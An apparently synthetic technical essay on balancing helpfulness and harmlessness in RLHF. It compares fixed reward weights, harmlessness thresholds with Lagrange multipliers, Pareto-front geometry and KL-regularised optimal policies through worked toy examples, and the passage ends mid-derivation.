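# Fixed Reward Weights, Non-Convex Pareto Fronts and Lagrange Multipliers in Balancing Helpfulness and Harmlessness

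## Helpfulness and harmlessness as two scores, and the weighted sum

A language model that answers questions from the public should be useful to the person asking without hurting that person or anyone else. Developers call these two aims helpfulness and harmlessness. For most requests, one good answer serves both. The aims conflict when, for example, someone asks how to open a particular lock without its key. The most complete answer is also the most useful one to a burglar, while a refusal carries no risk but helps nobody. A developer who trains a model on both aims therefore needs a rule for how much of one to give up for the other.

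One way to balance helpfulness and harmlessness is to score each response on both and add the scores using a fixed weight. Another is to set a minimum level of harmlessness and maximize helpfulness while meeting that minimum. Under some conditions, the two methods lead to the same model.

### Policies and reward models

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then adjusts the language model to produce responses the second model rates highly. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats the prompt as the situation and the entire response as a single action. An episode is one prompt and one response, because in the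 standard set-up the response does not affect which prompt comes next. The policy is therefore the language model, which gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). A deterministic policy always gives the same response to the same prompt, while a stochastic policy may spread its probability over several.

The second model, the *reward model*, takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers fit it to pairs of responses in which an annotator has marked the better one. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring response 1 to response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the scores are equal, the model predicts that annotators will split evenly. If one response leads by one point, it predicts that about 73 per cent will prefer that response, and if it leads by two points,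 about 88 per cent. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves these predictions unchanged, so a score of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses.

A developer could fit one reward model to comparisons that mix the two aims. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained models on helpfulness alone, harmlessness alone or both, and found that the combined models often did worse than the single-aim ones. A merged score also contains a trade-off that nobody chose, because it results from the annotators' habits and the mix of data. With two separate reward models, as in *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), developers can choose the trade-off when they train the language model.

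Each response has a helpfulness score r and a harmlessness score g, with higher being better on both. A policy produces many responses to many prompts, so we score it by averaging r and g over prompts drawn from the training distribution and responses drawn from the policy. These averages are the expected helpfulness E[r] and the expected harmlessness E[g]. Each policy can then be plotted as a point, with E[r] on the horizontal axis and E[g] on the vertical axis.

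Averaging loses information. An E[g] of 5 could come from a model whose every response scores 5, or from one that scores 10 half the time and 0 the other half, and a developer might feel very differently about the two. Dai and colleagues first require every response to be safe, then relax this to a requirement on the average because reinforcement learning has no easy way to guarantee the stricter version. Most work on the subject makes the same concession.

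### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Reward models are imperfect stand-ins for human judgement, and a policy trained hard enough against one can drift into text that scores well and reads as nonsense. The standard guard is a charge for moving away from the *reference model*, meaning the language model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a given prompt is

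KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

summed over the possible responses y. It is zero when the two policies agree exactly. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses and the trained policy always gives the first, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. It grows large when the trained policy favours responses that the reference model almost never produces.

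The developer maximises the expected score minus a coefficient β times the policy's average divergence from its starting point. A large β keeps the policy close to that point, while a small β lets it move further away to increase the score. Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular form of regularisation, present in most RLHF implementations as of 2026. The penalty affects which policies a weighted sum can select, but the effect is easier to see once the problem without it is clear, so the formulas that follow set β to zero.

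### Two ways to state the problem

The *weighted sum*, or linear scalarization, is the single objective

maximise E[r] + λE[g],

where the developer picks λ, zero or greater, before training and leaves it alone. It acts as an exchange rate. With λ = 2, one point of expected harmlessness is worth two points of expected helpfulness. Many papers write the same thing with weights that add up to one, as wE[r] + (1−w)E[g]. Only the ratio of the weights matters, as Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes on sequential decisions, so the two forms agree when w = 1/(1+λ). A λ of 1 means equal weights, and a λ of 4 puts a weight of 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on harmlessness. The one case that no finite λ covers is w = 0, where helpfulness counts for nothing.

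Researchers often train at several weights to see the resulting trade-offs. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) varies the weight between the two rewards in experiments on a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. It holds the KL divergence at a target of 0.1 so that no run gains an advantage by moving further from the reference model.

The *constrained* form is

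maximise E[r] subject to E[g] ≥ b,

where b is the threshold that expected harmlessness must reach. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, describe such thresholds as minimum performance requirements. The usual way to train under one is to attach a *Lagrange multiplier* to it. This is again a weight λ on harmlessness, but now the training procedure adjusts it, raising λ while the policy falls short of the threshold and lowering it, never below zero, when there is room to spare. The quantity being balanced is the *Lagrangian*, E[r] + λ(E[g] − b), and the policy tries to make it large while the adjustments to λ push it down.

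A developer needs different kinds of knowledge to set a weight and to set a threshold. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties, stresses that a coefficient fixes a trade-off but not the level reached. Its example is a language model that must produce no unsafe responses. Under a fixed weight, the model may produce a few in return for a modest gain in helpfulness, with no record in the objective that anyone accepted the exchange. With a threshold, the required level is explicit and can be checked.

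A harmlessness threshold needs a meaningful zero, which ordinary reward models lack. Adding 3 to every harmlessness score raises E[r] + λE[g] by 3λ for every policy, so the same policy still scores highest. But a threshold of b = 5 becomes 3 points easier to meet, and the developer must raise it to 8 to require the same behaviour. Dai and colleagues also train their harmlessness model on labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe, so that a score of zero falls at the boundary between them. Rescaling the scores affects both the threshold and the weighted sum. If every g doubles, the developer must double the threshold to keep the same requirement, or halve λ to keep the same exchange rate.

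### Dominance, the attainable set and the front

One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both expected scores and strictly better on at least one. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy dominates it, so any policy that improves on one of its scores must do worse on the other. The *attainable set* contains all pairs (E[r], E[g]) that the policies under consideration can achieve, and the *Pareto front* contains the pairs that the Pareto-optimal policies achieve.

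Whether a policy is Pareto-optimal depends on which other policies are under consideration, so Grand-Clément defines Pareto optimality relative to a class of policies. The same notes give an example of a decision that may repeat over several steps. Among policies that must behave the same way at every step, one with the score pair (2/3, 8/3) is Pareto-optimal. If policies may change their behaviour from one step to the next, a policy can score (2/3, 10/3), so the first policy is no longer Pareto-optimal. For a language model, the class depends on which probability distributions over responses the model may use and whether the network can represent them.

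A policy is *weakly* Pareto-optimal if no other policy beats it on both scores at once. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five possible actions, two of which score (0.8, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.2). The action scoring (0.8, 0.2) is weakly Pareto-optimal because no action exceeds 0.8 on the first score, but it is plainly the worse of the two. An objective that puts no weight on the second score rates these two actions equally, while one that puts any positive weight on it favors (0.8, 0.7).

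The shape of the front matters a great deal later, and the vocabulary is a trap. Here a front is *convex* if it has no inward dent: take any two points on it, draw the straight line between them, and no part of that line passes beyond the front towards higher scores. A *non-convex* front has a dent that some such line crosses. With both scores maximised, the good corner of the picture is the upper right, and a convex front bulges towards it. (A mathematician looking at the curve alone would call it the graph of a concave function, which does not help.)

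Much of the optimisation literature minimises losses, and its pictures are the other way up, with the good corner at the lower left. Take the quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1) that bulges away from the origin. If both coordinates are scores to maximise, this is a convex front. If both are losses to minimise, as in an example that Ramirez and colleagues use, the straight line between the endpoints runs closer to the good corner than the arc does, and the very same curve is a non-convex front. Papers on language models also mix the conventions, maximising a helpfulness reward while keeping a harm *cost* low. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes its constraint this way, as an expected cost at or below a threshold. A cost is harmlessness with its sign reversed, c = −g, and the translation is mechanical:

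| | Scores maximised (the convention here) | Losses and costs minimised |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | g, higher is better | c = −g, lower is better |
| Requirement | E[g] ≥ b | E[c] ≤ −b |
| Weighted sum | maximise E[r] + λE[g] | minimise −E[r] + λE[c] |
| Good corner of the picture | upper right | lower left |

### One prompt, three responses

A very small example is enough to test most of the arguments about weights and constraints. Suppose there is one prompt, a request for information with both legitimate and dangerous uses, and only three possible responses. The scores are invented.

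| Response | Helpfulness r | Harmlessness g |
|---|---|---|
| A, a full answer | 10 | 0 |
| B, a safe partial answer | 4 | 4 |
| C, a refusal | 0 | 10 |

The choice among these three responses is realistic. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained models to choose among a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that keeps to high-level guidance, and a refusal that points the user elsewhere. In one test prompt, the user asks for the battery, current and circuit resistance needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave the figures, as in response A. GPT-5 withheld them, pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier, which is close to response B. OpenAI's training also scores each response separately for helpfulness and safety, but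 it multiplies the two scores instead of taking a weighted sum. A refusal can earn some helpfulness by suggesting good alternatives, but response C is a flat refusal and earns none.

Each of the three policies always gives a single response, A, B or C. A scores 10 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, B scores 4 on both, and C scores 0 on helpfulness and 10 on harmlessness. No response dominates another, so each policy is Pareto-optimal among the three, and a developer could have a defensible reason for wanting any of them.

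### Three questions about a fixed weight

Suppose the developer wants B and plans to train on a weighted sum. The question of whether a fixed weight can produce a given policy has three parts, and an argument that settles one may leave the others open.

Whether a policy maximises some weighted sum depends only on the geometry of the attainable set. A Pareto-optimal point is *supported* if it maximises the weighted sum over that set for some λ, and *unsupported* otherwise. Grand-Clément proves that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum when the attainable set has the right shape.

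A policy can maximise the weighted sum without being the only one that does. Qiu and colleagues give a case with two responses scoring (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). With equal weights, both responses have a weighted sum of 0.5, and so does every policy that mixes them at random. All of these policies are maximisers, so they all pass the previous test. But a developer who wants the even mixture, with expected scores of (0.5, 0.5), cannot guarantee it by setting equal weights, because training could end at either extreme and still maximise the weighted sum.

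Training can fail to reach the policy that maximises the weighted sum, even when that policy is the unique maximiser at the weight the developer chose. Developers change a neural network's parameters in small steps, guided by a limited sample of responses, rather than searching over all policies. Li and colleagues point out that the KL-penalised objective is concave when one optimises over every possible policy, so any local maximum is also a global one, but that this property is lost when one optimises over a network's parameters.

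## When every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum

A policy that maximises a weighted sum of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores is never dominated if both weights are positive. For every Pareto-optimal policy to be reachable by some choice of weights, the set of attainable score pairs must be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two attainable pairs contains only attainable pairs.

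### Positive weights rule out dominated policies

Suppose a policy π maximises E[r] + λE[g] for some λ > 0. If another policy π′ dominated π, it would score at least as well on both helpfulness, E[r], and harmlessness, E[g], and strictly better on one of them. Since both scores have positive weight, π′ would then have a larger weighted sum than π, which contradicts the assumption that π maximises it. So no policy dominates π.

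This argument holds for an attainable set of any shape, whether three isolated points or a smooth region. Qiu and colleagues use the same reasoning for both stochastic and deterministic policies. The argument requires a true maximiser, so a training run that stops short of one may well end at a dominated policy.

### The converse needs a supporting line

The converse starts from a Pareto-optimal policy, with scores (r\*, g\*), and looks for a weight that it maximises. It helps to picture what a weight does. All score pairs with the same weighted sum lie on one straight line, which slopes downwards, and a higher weighted sum corresponds to a parallel line further up and to the right. A policy maximises the weighted sum if no attainable pair lies beyond its line. Such a line is a *supporting line* of the attainable set. When the set is convex, every Pareto-optimal pair has one with the right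 slope:

1. Consider the quadrant of score pairs (x, y) with x > r\* and y > g\*. These pairs beat the policy on both scores, so none of them is attainable.
2. The quadrant is convex, and so, by assumption, is the attainable set. For any two convex sets with no point in common, some straight line has one set on each side. There are therefore numbers a, b and c, with a and b not both zero, such that ax + by is at most c on the attainable set and at least c on the quadrant.
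3. Neither a nor b is negative. The quadrant runs on forever to the right and upwards, so if a were negative, a point far enough to the right would bring ax + by below c. The same goes for b and points far enough up.
4. The pair (r\*, g\*) is attainable, so ar\* + bg\* is at most c. It is also the corner of the quadrant, with points of the quadrant as close to it as one likes, so ar\* + bg\* is at least c. It therefore equals c, and no attainable pair does better.

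The policy thus maximises aE[r] + bE[g]. If a is positive, dividing by a gives the weighted sum with λ = b/a. If a is zero, the policy maximises harmlessness alone, which is the only case that no finite λ covers.

Step 2 uses the convexity of the attainable set. If the set had a dent at (r\*, g\*), it could extend around the corner of the quadrant on both sides, and then no straight line would separate the set from the quadrant.

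Miettinen's 1999 textbook *Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization* gives a classical theorem for each direction, and Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend both to policies. Maximising a weighted sum with positive weights always gives a Pareto-optimal policy, but a Pareto-optimal policy is only guaranteed to maximise a sum with non-negative weights, one of which may be zero.

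### Why randomising makes the attainable set convex

Any two policies π₁ and π₂ can be mixed into a third that responds to each prompt x as π₁ would with probability α, and as π₂ would otherwise. The mixture gives response y the probability απ₁(y|x) + (1−α)π₂(y|x), so it is also a stochastic policy. Expected scores are averages over responses, so the mixture's expected helpfulness is α times that of π₁ plus (1−α) times that of π₂, and the same holds for expected harmlessness. As α goes from 0 to 1, the score pair moves along the straight line from π₂'s scores to π₁'s. The attainable set of all stochastic policies is therefore convex.

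A language model can mix two policies without a separate coin flip, because it already samples its words at random. If it begins a refusal half the time and an answer the other half, and finishes whichever it began, it mixes the two equally. This argument relies on averaging the probabilities of responses. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks instead gives a third network whose scores may be far from the line between the scores of the first two. The set of policies that a particular network can represent may therefore not be convex.

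Even the mathematical result is harder to prove when a policy takes many decisions in a row. A policy that blends two others' action probabilities at each step will visit situations in different proportions from either, so its scores can fall off the line between theirs. Choosing between the two policies with a single coin toss at the start restores the line, but the policy then has to remember the toss. According to Lu and colleagues, researchers believed for more than a decade that policies without such memory had non-convex sets of attainable scores, and this was the main reason for thinking that weighted sums could not find every Pareto-optimal policy. Lu and colleagues prove that these sets are convex. They show that if a policy is not optimal for any weights, small changes to it can move its scores in any direction. A series of such changes can then move one policy's scores in a straight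 line to another's.

For problems with finitely many situations, actions and steps, Qiu and colleagues reach the stronger conclusion that the attainable set is a convex *polytope*, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners (their Proposition 4.1). They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, rather than by its action probabilities. These frequencies satisfy linear conditions: none is negative, they sum to one at each step, and the frequency of arriving in a situation matches the frequency of acting there. The frequencies that meet these conditions form a convex polytope. Expected scores are linear in the frequencies, so the attainable set is a convex polytope too. With two scores it is a polygon.

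The flat sides close the gap between positive and non-negative weights. Proposition 4.2 of Qiu and colleagues gives the full correspondence:

| Policies allowed | Both weights positive | One weight may be zero |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | The maximisers are exactly the Pareto-optimal policies | The maximisers are exactly the weakly Pareto-optimal policies |
| Deterministic | Every maximiser is Pareto-optimal, but some Pareto-optimal policies may maximise no sum | Every maximiser is weakly Pareto-optimal, but some weakly Pareto-optimal policies may maximise no sum |

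### Zero weights and curved fronts

With λ = 0, policies that tie on helpfulness can differ in harmlessness, so the maximiser may be only weakly Pareto-optimal. On a polygon, a developer can always avoid this risk by using a small enough positive λ, which still maximises helpfulness but breaks any ties in favour of harmlessness. In the example with responses A, B and C, policy A maximises helpfulness and remains the unique maximiser of the weighted sum for every λ below 1.

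A curved front leaves no such margin. Suppose the attainable set is the quarter disc of helpfulness and harmlessness scores (x, y) with x² + y² ≤ 1 and x, y ≥ 0. The pair (1, 0) is Pareto-optimal, since every other attainable pair has less helpfulness. Its only supporting line with λ ≥ 0 is vertical, where λ = 0. For any positive λ, however small, the weighted sum x + λy is largest at a different point, (1, λ)/√(1+λ²). With λ = 0.01, that point is about (0.99995, 0.01).

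Moving along the arc from (1, 0) by an angle of 0.1 radians gains about 0.1 of harmlessness and loses about 0.005 of helpfulness, an exchange rate of 20 to 1. At 0.01 radians the rate is 200 to 1, and it grows without limit closer to (1, 0). Any positive weight on harmlessness, however small, therefore makes some move away from (1, 0) worthwhile. In 1968 Arthur Geoffrion called a Pareto-optimal point *properly efficient* if the exchange rates there are bounded. Belkeziz's *Proper Efficiency in Nonconvex Vector-Maximization-Problems* summarises the resulting theory. If the feasible choices form a convex set and the objectives are concave functions, positive weights reach exactly the properly efficient points. In the fully linear case, they reach every Pareto-optimal point.

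Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, recall a 1953 theorem of Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell: in a closed convex set, every Pareto-optimal point is a limit of points that maximise sums with positive weights, even if it does not maximise such a sum itself. With two objectives, every limit of such maximisers is also Pareto-optimal, but with three it may not be. Their example is a tilted cone in which the maximisers approach (0, 1, 0), although (0, 1, 1) is attainable and better. A developer who added a third score, such as honesty, could not assume that driving one weight towards zero leads to a Pareto-optimal policy.

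Che and colleagues also give an exact rule that doesn't use limits. A point of a closed convex set is Pareto-optimal if and only if you can find it by maximising a weighted sum, then maximising another among the points that tied, and so on, with all weights positive in the last round. Two scores need at most two rounds. For (1, 0) on the quarter disc, the first round maximises helpfulness alone, and (1, 0) is the only maximiser, so the second round has no tie to break.

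If a language model has a maximum response length and a finite list of prompts, the set of responses is finite and the attainable set is a polygon. The attainable set has a curved boundary when a developer limits how far the policy may move from the reference model, or when the prompts vary continuously.

### The partial answer drops off the front

As long as the policy must always give the same response, the full answer A at (10, 0), the partial answer B at (4, 4) and the refusal C at (0, 10) are all Pareto-optimal. Now let the policy randomise. Giving A half the time and C half the time scores

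½(10, 0) + ½(0, 10) = (5, 5),

which beats B on both scores. So does any mixture of A and C that gives the full answer more than 40 and less than 60 per cent of the time, and the two end points of that range, at (4, 6) and (6, 4), also dominate B.

If a policy gives B with some probability q, moving that probability to A and C in equal parts raises both expected scores by q. So no Pareto-optimal policy ever gives B, and the front is the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10).

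The coverage theorem holds here, but it doesn't help a developer who wanted B. Every Pareto-optimal policy now maximises some weighted sum because B is no longer Pareto-optimal once randomising is allowed. Any weight that failed to select B before still fails to select it.

The counterexample that Qiu and colleagues use for deterministic policies works the same way. It has four actions, scoring (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0.65, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). With weight w on the first score, the first three have weighted sums of w, 0.5 and 0.3 + 0.35w, and the third is never the largest. So (0.65, 0.3) is Pareto-optimal but maximises no weighted sum. (The text names (0.6, 0.2) as the missed action, but that is a slip, since (0.65, 0.3) dominates it.) If policies may randomise, one that takes the first action 35 per cent of the time and the second 65 per cent scores (0.675, 0.325). This dominates (0.65, 0.3),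 which is then no longer on the Pareto front, as happened with B.

### Is the coin flip really better?

Most people would say that a model that flips a coin, giving dangerous instructions on heads and refusing on tails, is worse than one that always gives a safe partial answer. Yet the coin-flipping model's average scores are one point higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the intuition, the scores or the averaging must be wrong.

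One can defend the average by supposing that the harmlessness score measures damage, with 10 meaning none and each point below 10 meaning one more unit. Then A does 10 units of damage, B does 6 and C does none. Over two requests, the coin flip would do 10 units on average, and two partial answers would do 12. On those numbers the coin flip is both less harmful and more helpful. The objection feels strong largely because B is described as safe, though its score of 4 is closer to the dangerous answer's 0 than to the refusal's 10.

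Anyone who still prefers B therefore has reason to doubt the scores. Suppose A, the dangerous answer, deserves a harmlessness score of −10 rather than 0, and the other scores stay the same. The three responses still rank in the same order on each score, but the even mixture of A and C now scores (5, 0), and no mixture of the two dominates B. B is back on the Pareto front and is the unique maximiser for any λ between 3/7 and 2/3. At λ = 0.5, for example, B has a weighted sum of 6, while A and C each have 5.

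Reward models give developers little help in choosing between 0 and −10, because their training data compares single responses with each other, never a guaranteed response with a gamble. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 4 means that about 98 per cent of annotators would choose the safer response, and a gap of 10 means that nearly all would. But annotators can agree almost unanimously about a trivial difference, so their agreement is a poor measure of how much worse one response is. Averaging uses the gaps as measures of severity, although the fitting procedure does not ensure that they are.

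People can also repeat a request, which is a problem for the coin flip that better scores for single responses would not fix. Someone who sends the same request three times has an 87.5 per cent chance of getting the full answer at least once, and with ten attempts the chance is 99.9 per cent. An average over single responses still counts half the responses as refusals. A model that always gives B reveals no more on the tenth attempt than on the first.

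Grand-Clément raises the more practical difficulty that a randomised policy may be hard to explain to practitioners, in medicine for instance, because it leaves part of the decision to a random number generator. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, instead define Pareto optimality over the whole distribution of returns rather than its average, for applications such as autonomous driving. Even a crude comparison of worst cases distinguishes the two policies here, because B never scores below 4 on harmlessness, while the coin flip scores 0 half the time.

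A threshold on expected harmlessness does not resolve the objection either, because it also constrains only an average. With a threshold of b = 4, the most helpful policy gives the full answer 60 per cent of the time and otherwise refuses, scoring (6, 4).

### Ties on a flat stretch

Suppose the developer accepts averaging and wants that 60–40 mixture. It is Pareto-optimal, so some weight must have it as a maximiser. A policy that gives A with probability p and C otherwise has the weighted sum

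10p + 10λ(1−p) = 10λ + 10(1−λ)p.

For λ below 1, the weighted sum is largest at p = 1, the full answer. For λ above 1, it is largest at p = 0, the refusal. At λ = 1 it equals 10 for every p, so the mixture the developer wants maximises it, but so do A, C and every other mixture of the two. The result of training at λ = 1 therefore depends on the starting policy and sampling noise.

In practice, a developer could not keep λ at the tie. If the reward model scored the full answer's helpfulness 0.1 too high, the tie would move to λ = 1.01, and training at λ = 1 would push the policy towards always giving the full answer.

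Qiu and colleagues add in Remark 4.9 that finding a particular policy on a flat stretch requires finding all the maximisers at its weight, which is computationally hard. They prefer Tchebycheff scalarization, a non-linear objective that can give each point on the stretch its own weight.

Lu and colleagues argue that ties of this kind, together with most algorithms' preference for deterministic policies, explain why methods based on weighted sums find so few of the policies they could find in theory. Their running example has two situations with two actions in each, and the choice of action does not affect which situation comes next. It therefore works like two equally common prompts with two possible responses each. In the first situation the actions score (5, 1) and (1, 5), and in the second they score (10, 1) and (5, 2). The best action in each situation is the one with the larger weighted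 sum, which gives three cases:

| λ | Best action in the first situation | Best action in the second | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | (5, 1) | (10, 1) | (7.5, 1) |
| between 1 and 5 | (1, 5) | (10, 1) | (5.5, 3) |
| above 5 | (1, 5) | (5, 2) | (3, 3.5) |

All other weights lead to one of these three deterministic policies. Only λ = 1 and λ = 5 reach the randomised policies in between, which make up the whole front apart from its three corners. A developer who tried a hundred weights spread over this range would probably see only three results.

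Each row of the table differs from the next in a single situation. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that this holds generally for Markov decision processes, the standard model of decisions over several steps. For almost all possible scores and transition probabilities, the policies at neighbouring corners of the front take different actions in just one situation, and with two objectives the front consists entirely of straight lines between neighbouring corners.

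Flat stretches therefore matter less when there are many different prompts. If a developer trains on 10,000 equally common prompts and scores run from 0 to 10, changing the response to one prompt moves each average by at most 0.001. As λ rises, the best policy switches prompts one by one from fuller answers to safer ones, and the corners lie close together. A long flat stretch remains only where many prompts switch at nearly the same exchange rate, as they might in a batch of near-identical requests. The network must also distinguish the prompts well enough to respond to them differently.

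Lu and colleagues remove the ties by changing the objective. They add a strongly concave function of the action probabilities to both rewards, choosing entropy, which is largest when the policy spreads its probability evenly. Every pair of positive weights then has exactly one best pair of scores, and a small change in the weights causes only a small change in those scores. On four simulated robot-control tasks, with five random seeds each, their method trained more stably and earned higher average returns over randomly drawn weights than earlier methods based on weighted sums. On one of the tasks, the largest of the four strengths they tried for the added term made training steady but lowered the final return, because the new objective was too far from the original rewards. In RLHF, the KL penalty is also strictly curved in the response probabilities, so it too leaves a single best policy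 at each weight.

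## What the penalty for leaving the reference model changes

In the example with a full answer A, a partial answer B and a refusal C, training at λ = 1 left A, C and every mixture of the two tied with a weighted sum of 10. A penalty for leaving the reference model breaks the tie. Suppose the reference model gives each response a third of the time, and β is 5. Always giving A, or always giving C, then has a KL divergence of log 3, or about 1.10, which reduces its value from 10 to 4.51. The even mixture of A and C stays closer to the reference model, with a divergence of about 0.41, so its value falls only to 7.97.

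The KL divergence is strictly convex, so a mixture of two different policies has a lower divergence than the average of their divergences. The mixture's expected scores equal the average of their scores. If two policies tied for the highest penalised value, a mixture of them would therefore have a higher value than both, so no such tie is possible.

### The best policy for each weight

There is a formula for the single best policy. For one prompt, let s(y) = r(y) + λg(y) be the weighted score of response y. The developer maximises

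Σ π(y)s(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

Now define the policy

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) exp(s(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(s(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives s(y) = β log[π_λ(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

β log Z − β KL(π‖π_λ).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is zero when π = π_λ and positive otherwise, so π_λ is the unique maximiser. With many prompts, the same formula applies to each one separately.

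*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives this formula for a helpfulness reward and a safety score. The result is much older. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and Dymetman (2026) notes in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that control theorists derived it in the 2000s and that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

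In the example at λ = 1, the weighted scores of A, B and C are 10, 8 and 10. Dividing by β = 5 and taking exponentials gives 7.39, 4.95 and 7.39. The reference probabilities are equal and cancel, so the policy produces A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.374, 0.251 and 0.374. Its expected helpfulness and harmlessness are both about 4.75.

π_λ is the unique optimum among all possible policies, but a neural network may be unable to represent it. In that case, as Zhang (2026) explains in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, maximising the penalised objective means finding the network policy with the smallest divergence from π_λ. Several network policies may be equally close, so the best one need not be unique.

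### The front for the penalised scores

For any λ of zero or more, π_λ is Pareto-optimal for the pair

(E[r] − βKL, E[g]),

which charges the penalty to helpfulness. With a positive λ, any policy that dominated π_λ on this pair would have a higher penalised sum. At λ = 0, a dominating policy would have to tie with π_λ on penalised helpfulness, and ties are impossible.

Conversely, every Pareto-optimal policy for the pair is π_λ for some finite λ, except possibly one with the highest attainable harmlessness. This is because mixing two policies gives at least the average of their penalised helpfulness and exactly the average of their harmlessness, so the front does not curve inward. In the example, the exception is always refusing, which scores 10 on harmlessness. No finite λ produces this policy, because the exponential in π_λ is never zero and so leaves some probability on A and B.

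The same policies are generally not Pareto-optimal for raw helpfulness and harmlessness. The policy at λ = 1 scores (4.75, 4.75), and a coin flip between A and C beats it with (5, 5). If we subtract 5 times the divergence from the reference model (β = 5) from helpfulness, the coin flip scores (2.97, 5) and the policy scores (4.67, 4.75), so neither dominates the other.

Raising the weight on harmlessness can improve both raw scores. For example, a reference model might have only two responses to a prompt, an insult that scores 0 on both helpfulness and harmlessness and a polite answer that scores 4 on both, and give them equally often. With β = 5, the trained policy gives the polite answer 69 per cent of the time if the developer ignores harmlessness (λ = 0) and 83 per cent of the time if λ = 1. Both average raw scores rise from 2.76 to 3.33, but penalised helpfulness falls from 2.39 to 2.13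 because the second policy is further from the reference model.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) restates the usual guarantee that maximizing a positively weighted sum of rewards gives a Pareto-optimal policy. This guarantee applies to an objective without a KL term, so a developer who trains with the penalty and then plots raw scores cannot assume that the plot shows the raw Pareto front.

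π_λ is still guaranteed to be Pareto-optimal on raw scores, but only among policies no further from the reference model than itself. If another policy had no greater divergence and dominated π_λ on raw scores, its penalised sum would be at least as high, which contradicts π_λ being the unique maximiser. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves a matching result for training on preferences, that a solution with a KL penalty also solves the problem with a KL limit equal to that solution's own divergence. Policies trained at different weights generally have different divergences, even with the same β, so each is the best for a different limit.

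### What happens to the partial answer as β falls

Without the penalty, no Pareto-optimal policy ever gave B once policies could randomise. With it, every π_λ gives B some of the time. At λ = 1, with the uniform reference model, B's probability is

1 / (1 + 2e^(2/β)).

B's probability is 25 per cent at β = 5, 16 per cent at β = 2, 6 per cent at β = 1 and 0.9 per cent at β = 0.5. As β approaches zero, so does B's probability, and the policy approaches an even split between A and C.

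The reference model determines which of the tied mixtures the policy approaches. A and C have equal weighted scores at λ = 1, so training never changes the ratio of their probabilities. If the reference model gave A 10 per cent of the time, B 60 per cent and C 30 per cent, the policy would approach giving A 25 per cent of the time and C 75 per cent.

No λ of zero or more raises B's probability to the reference model's one third, because B's weighted score, 4 + 4λ, is always below the average of A's and C's, 5 + 5λ. At β = 5, B's probability peaks at 25.5 per cent, when λ is about 0.8. A developer who wants B most of the time needs a reference model that already produces it most of the time. If the reference model gives B 90 per cent of the time and splits the rest evenly, the trained policy at λ = 1 and β = 5 still gives B 86 per cent of the time. With a weaker penalty, at β = 0.5, that share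 drops to 14 per cent.

A small β also brings back most of the sensitivity that ties caused. Under the uniform reference model, the odds of A against C are e^(10(1−λ)/β). Moving λ from 0.99 to 1.01 barely changes these odds at β = 5, but at β = 0.1 it raises the probability of refusal from 27 to 73 per cent. Errors in the reward model also have a larger effect when β is small. Scoring A's helpfulness 0.1 too high multiplies its odds against C by 1.02 at β = 5 and by 2.7 at β = 0.1.

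*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) calls the resulting loss of flexibility a "capability tax". With a small KL coefficient β, the policy concentrates on the responses that score best under the training weights. If different weights favour another response, the policy scores poorly under them. In the example, a policy trained at λ = 0.9 with a tiny β almost always gives A, which is of little use to someone who would have chosen λ = 1.1 and wanted C.

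### How fast harmlessness responds to the weight

The formula for π_λ also shows how much a small change in λ matters. Raising λ multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its harmlessness, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Differentiating gives

dπ_λ(y)/dλ = π_λ(y)(g(y) − E[g])/β.

Responses safer than the policy's current average become more likely, and the others become less likely. Multiplying by g(y) and summing over responses gives

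dE[g]/dλ = Var(g)/β,

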